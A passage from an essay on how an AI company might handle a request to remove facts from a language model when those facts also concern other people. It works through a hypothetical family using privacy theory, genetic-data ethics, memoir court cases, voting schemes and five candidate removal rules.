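The best argument for individual control is that some people need to get away from someone. Suppose Camila had left Xavier because he was violent. If removal required his agreement, he could refuse, and the chatbot would continue to link her to him and to their town. Even asking him could be dangerous, because he would learn that she was trying to disappear. The AI company could exempt people in danger, but they would then have to prove the danger to a stranger who works there, perhaps with police or medical records.

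Individual control protects whoever makes the request, though, and that isn't always the more vulnerable person. If Xavier didn't want to acknowledge his son Wyatt, he could use the same right to remove the fact that he is Wyatt's father. If Dana had published an account of being mistreated by Camila, removing everything about Camila from the model would also remove that account. Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) warn in *Memory Undone* that erasure can silence people as well as protect them. The exception for freedom of expression might save Dana's account, but it would do little to help Wyatt.

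These examples show that some requests need a closer look and that a company can't always tell which ones from the request alone, but the examples don't justify a general veto.

### Owners and co-owners

Sandra Petronio's communication privacy management theory describes how people handle private information once others know it. According to Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, people believe they own their private information and treat those they tell as "authorized co-owners". They expect co-owners to follow rules about who else may know, how much they may pass on, and how far they may use their own judgment. When people break these rules or never agreed on any, Petronio calls the result "privacy turbulence".

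According to Petronio's CPM Center, a person who confides in someone expects to keep total control of the information, and the confidant becomes responsible for looking after it. Co-ownership in this sense does not give the confidant an equal vote. If Camila told Dana about a secret marriage, Dana would be a co-owner of that information, but the theory would give her no reason to insist that a chatbot retain it.

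Xavier is harder to place in the theory because the marriage was his from the beginning, and nobody confided it to him. The theory recognizes boundaries that belong to a group, such as a family, and holds that members need to coordinate their rules, but it doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail if they can't. It also describes what people believe and do, so it can predict that Xavier will feel wronged without establishing that he has been.

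In research that Petronio and Child review, Campbell-Salome studied young women who had health insurance through their parents. The women wanted to control their own health information, even if they accepted that their parents, as policyholders, had a right to it. Fearing that their parents would find out about stigmatized services, some put off treatment, paid out of pocket for covered care, or lied. If a company automatically alerted co-subjects such as a spouse or parent to a request to be forgotten, some people would probably avoid making one.

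Expectations also vary between countries. Liu and Wang found that Chinese social media users were more concerned with protecting other people's privacy, while American users were more concerned with the consequences for their own. A rule that seems natural in one country may therefore surprise users in another.

### Families and joint accounts

The most developed arguments for treating information as shared concern genetic data. Costello (2021), in *Genetic Data and the Right to Privacy*, argues that genetic data expose the weakness of an individualistic idea of privacy, and finds the beginnings of a relational idea in existing law, including the rulings on DNA. In Cormack's summary, Costello proposes that privacy assessments count harm to other people as well as to the person who gave the sample.

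The proposal has practical problems, some of which Costello acknowledges. It is unclear how distant a relative could be and still have a say over someone's genetic data, or whether any one relative would care enough to enforce it. Cormack's answer is to make the organization that holds the data responsible for protecting everyone the data describes. A regulator could then act even if no relative complained.

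That answer suits a language model fairly well. The company would have to consider Xavier's potential loss whether or not he objected. But Costello is concerned with people who lose privacy because of someone else's decision. Xavier would lose publicity, and we would need a further argument to show that this loss deserves the same protection.

In medicine, Michael Parker and Anneke Lucassen have proposed treating genetic information like money in a joint bank account. Under this model, as *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* explains, clinics would routinely share a patient's genetic results with family members unless this put the patient at risk of serious harm. Usually, the results are confidential to the patient, and doctors disclose them without consent only in rare cases.

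For *Is this knowledge mine and nobody else's?*, Dheensa, Fenwick and Lucassen (2016) interviewed 33 adults in England, most of whom had a hereditary cancer syndrome or were at risk of one. Almost all regarded genetic information as belonging to the family, but they considered the effects of a condition on their own lives more personal. None thought the privacy of the information was a reason for doctors to respect a patient's refusal to share it.

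The patients still wanted some control. Many wanted doctors to tell them how their information would be used, and one said that having no choice would make her feel "a bit powerless". Some thought doctors should ask for permission but share the information even if the patient said no.

The sample probably overrepresented people who favor sharing. The participants had volunteered, and none had withheld results from their relatives, although three had relatives who had withheld information from them. One of the researchers, Lucassen, helped develop the joint account model.

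Health services have only partly adopted the joint account model. *A scoping review of distributed ledger technology in genomics* states that joint accounts have not been put into practice, for legal, ethical and practical reasons. But Dheensa and colleagues describe British professional guidelines based on the idea. These recommend a consent form on which patients acknowledge that their results may inform relatives' care, rather than agree or disagree to it.

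The joint account model supports Xavier less than its name suggests. Relatives have a claim to genetic results because they may be unaware of a risk they could act on. Xavier already knows whom he married and will still know after the fact is removed from a chatbot. He would lose other people's access to that fact, but the joint account model justifies sharing information with relatives, not with the public. Its exception for serious harm would also protect Camila if Xavier were violent.

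### Dependencies without ownership

Another approach is to examine how information about one person reveals something about another, without deciding who owns a fact. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) identifies three ways this happens: through social ties, similarities and differences. In Camila's case, it happens through social ties and differences.

In her review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, Natalie Ram describes several kinds of tie-based dependency. In a "passthrough", one person hands over information about another, as Xavier did when he named his wife on his page. In a "bycatch", someone collecting information about one person also picks up information about another, as a company would if it gathered Dana's CV for its training data and learned about Camila. A tie can also identify an unknown person through a known one, as the phrase "Xavier's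 wife" does.

A difference-based dependency arises when one person's disclosure makes another person stand out. If most people disclose something, an observer may become suspicious of anyone who doesn't. Removal may also draw attention to the missing fact by leaving a gap in what a model can name.

Barocas and Levy reject the idea that privacy is purely an individual choice, but they don't conclude that everyone should have to consult everyone else. In a passage that Ram quotes, they argue that people can barely make good decisions about their own privacy, so the law should not rely on them to look after other people's interests too. This counts against making Camila collect signatures, but also against relying on her request as the only safeguard, since she can't be expected to know what the removal will do to Dana.

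### Two memoirs

Xavier's best argument may be that the marriage is part of his own life and he has a right to tell his own story. Courts have considered this argument in disputes over memoirs, and two of them reached opposite results.

In *Bonome v. Kaysen* (Massachusetts Superior Court, 2004), Joseph Bonome sued his former partner, the writer Susanna Kaysen, over a memoir about her chronic pain. The memoir described their sexual relationship in detail and raised the question of whether he had once tried to rape her. Kaysen called him only her "boyfriend" and changed his occupation and where he came from, but his family, friends and many of his clients recognized him.

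The judge accepted that the details were private and that Bonome had a legitimate interest in keeping them so, but dismissed the claim. The book dealt with matters of legitimate public concern, including when unwanted intimacy becomes non-consensual, and the details about Bonome served that discussion. The judge also considered it critical that Kaysen was telling her own story, which "inextricably involves" Bonome. She had not named him, which counted in her favor because only people who already knew of the relationship could identify him.

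In the English case, Niema Ash wrote a book about her years as a close friend of the Canadian folk musician Loreena McKennitt, who guarded her privacy carefully. The High Court prohibited further publication of a significant part of the book, including passages on McKennitt's health and her grief after her fiancé drowned. Ash argued in the Court of Appeal (*Ash & Anor v McKennitt & Ors*, 2006) that these were her experiences too and that she had a right to tell her own story.

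The judges disagreed. They thought readers would buy the book for what it revealed about McKennitt, and that it was not really about Ash. The confidence was "shared" only in the sense that McKennitt had confided in Ash, who knew she should respect it. The court contrasted this with an earlier case about a footballer's casual sexual relationships, in which the two women's wish to talk had weakened his claim to secrecy.

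Differences in the law explain part of the contrast. The American judge applied the First Amendment, which strongly protects true statements on matters of public concern, while the English judges balanced privacy against free expression and gave neither automatic priority. The facts also differed. Kaysen wrote about her own illness and hid her partner's name, while Ash wrote mainly about someone else and put that person's name in the title.

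Xavier's page is closer to Kaysen's memoir, since the sentence about moving to the coast with his wife is about his own life. The page reveals much less than either book. In the Massachusetts case, the relationship was well known, and the dispute was over its intimate details. The English judge refused to protect many passages because they were bland, vague or already public. Camila would therefore find it hard to use these rulings to make Xavier delete the sentence.

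The rulings give much weaker support to an AI company that wants to keep the marriage in its model. The Massachusetts Superior Court distinguished Kaysen from a disinterested third party telling Bonome's story, and the company can fairly be called a disinterested third party. Neither case gave a writer the right to have someone else repeat the story. A person's interest in telling their own life is therefore a strong reason to leave Xavier's page alone, but it does little to justify letting him veto a change to the model.

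### Changing an author's name

Academic publishers face a similar question when an author's former name appears on a joint paper. Some let transgender authors change their names on published papers, and at least some don't require the coauthors to agree. Even telling the coauthors could reveal that the author is transgender, which is a good reason not to.

These policies support individual control, but the coauthors lose little because the paper still has the same number of authors and everyone keeps the credit. If a model forgot that Camila wrote a paper with Dana, it might present Dana as the only author, which would be false and could embarrass Dana. A company could reduce the problem by teaching the model that Dana wrote the paper with an unnamed coauthor. Anyone who looked up the paper could still find Camila's name, so this would protect Camila less than removing the paper altogether.

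### Asking everyone, or letting them vote

The London studio Projects by IF built two prototypes for *Shared and competing rights* and showed them to members of the public. Both involved several people in a decision about shared data. In the first, when a person leaving a social network asked for an archive of their activity, everyone who appeared in it got a notification and could choose what information about them to include. In the second, an internet provider released a home's browsing history only if every registered resident agreed, and offered mediation if they didn't.

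People were very positive about getting an alert when someone else moved data about them, but the designers doubted that alerts would be practical. The designers also noted that data can describe people who have never used a service and would be hard to notify. The findings are informal, with no sample size or figures, and they concern copying data rather than deleting it. Someone who wants an alert when a friend copies their messages may not expect one when a friend asks to be forgotten.

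A vote could settle disputes without giving anyone a veto. Squicciarini and colleagues proposed one for shared data on social networks, using the Clarke tax, a method from economics that discourages people from exaggerating how much they care. Each person states how many points they would give up to get the result they want, and the side with the most points wins. Anyone whose vote changes the result pays a tax equal to the net loss this causes the others:

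$$t_i = \max_{o}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(o) - \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(o^*)$$

Here $v_j(o)$ is the value that person $j$ puts on option $o$, and $o^*$ is the option that wins when everyone votes.

Suppose a photo shows Camila, Xavier and Dana at Dana's prize ceremony. Camila wants it removed and the others want to keep it.

| Person | Preference | Points | Result without this person | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
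| Camila | Remove | 10 | Keep, by 9 to 0 | 9 |
| Xavier | Keep | 6 | Remove, by 10 to 3 | 0 |
| Dana | Keep | 3 | Remove, by 10 to 6 | 0 |

Removal wins by 10 points to 9. Camila gives up 9 points because, without her vote, the others would have kept the photo, but she still gains 1 point overall. If Dana claimed that keeping the photo was worth 5 points to her, her side would win by 11 to 10. But she would then owe 4 points for a result worth only 3 to her, so she would do better to tell the truth.

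The method fails if people coordinate their claims. If Xavier and Dana each claimed 11 points, their side would win by 22 to 10. Neither would pay anything, because either claim alone would be enough to win. A family that wanted to overrule one member could easily do this.

It also lets others outbid a person whose safety is at stake. A violent former husband might value keeping a photo highly, and a woman hiding from him might run out of points. The tax may be reasonable for disputes between friends over party photos, but it isn't a good way to decide who can be forgotten.

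### Five rules for Camila's request

A company could choose among five rules for facts that involve both Camila and other people. Her birthplace concerns only her, so the company would remove it under any of these rules if her request were valid.

| Rule | Who is protected | Who loses | Must the company find the co-subjects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's request is enough | Camila | Xavier, Wyatt and Dana, who lose their links to her | No |
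| Everyone must agree | Anyone who wants to keep a fact | Camila, if one person refuses or doesn't reply | Yes |
| Co-subjects get notice and may object | Co-subjects who reply in time | Camila, because they learn of her request | Yes |
| Remove only the link | Camila, and other people's separate facts | Xavier and Dana, to a limited extent | No |
| Weigh each fact by its sensitivity | Whoever would suffer more | Whoever would suffer less | Not necessarily |

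If Camila's request alone were enough, the company would remove the marriage, the fact that Wyatt is her child, and the joint paper. It would keep the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, which is probably not her data. It would need to verify only Camila's identity. Each co-subject would have the same right. The main weakness is that removing the joint paper could deprive Dana of a true account of her work without giving her any chance to explain why it matters.

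If everyone had to consent, the company would have to find each person and verify their identity. A model may produce Xavier's name and job but not his email address, and *Privacy Implications of Contacting the At-Risk Relatives of Patients* points out that contact details are themselves personal information. Camila could supply his address, but she could also give one of her own and consent while posing as him. To prevent that, the company might ask Xavier and Dana for identity documents, which would mean collecting more data about two people in order to forget a third. If Wyatt is a child, a parent would have to decide for him, and his parents might be the people who disagree.

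If removal needed everyone's consent, many requests would fail because someone never replied. *Approaching confidentiality at a familial level in genomic medicine* notes that patients reportedly seldom refuse outright to tell relatives about a genetic risk, but often delay or never do it. If Camila had written a paper with 19 other people, and each independently had a 95% chance of replying and agreeing, she would get everyone's consent only about 38% of the time.

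The company could notify co-subjects and give them a right to object. Silence wouldn't block a removal, but the company would still need contact details, and the notice could put Camila in danger. A safer version would let co-subjects complain after the removal. Xavier might notice that a chatbot no longer names his wife and ask the company to reconsider. The company wouldn't need to look for him, though its reply could still confirm that Camila had made a request. Allowing later complaints works best with an output filter, which the company can easily reverse.

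**Removing only the link.** The company would break each of Camila's links to other people, as the link rule for output filters does for her marriage. The model could still state that Xavier is married and that Dana had a coauthor. This resembles what Kaysen did in her memoir and has the same limitation, since people who know the couple can fill in the name. The company already has the names it needs, so it doesn't have to contact anyone. But unlearning methods often damage nearby facts, so for now a filter would probably apply this rule more reliably than a change to the weights.

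If the company weighed facts by sensitivity, it would compare the harm of keeping each fact with the harm of removing it. Disclosing the marriage may reveal Camila's sexual orientation or help someone find her, while Xavier loses little if a chatbot can't name his wife. Wyatt's age would favor removing the fact that he is Camila's child. The joint paper is a public, professional record, and removing it could mislead people about Dana's work, so the company might keep it or leave out only Camila's name.

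An accurate assessment could require asking Camila the most intrusive questions, such as why she wants to be forgotten and whether she is afraid of Xavier. The company could avoid most of these questions by sorting facts into categories in advance. It could remove family relationships on one person's request, and keep joint professional work unless the requester gave a reason to hide it. Camila could then have her marriage removed without explaining herself or alerting Xavier, and would need to give a reason only for the paper she wrote with Dana.
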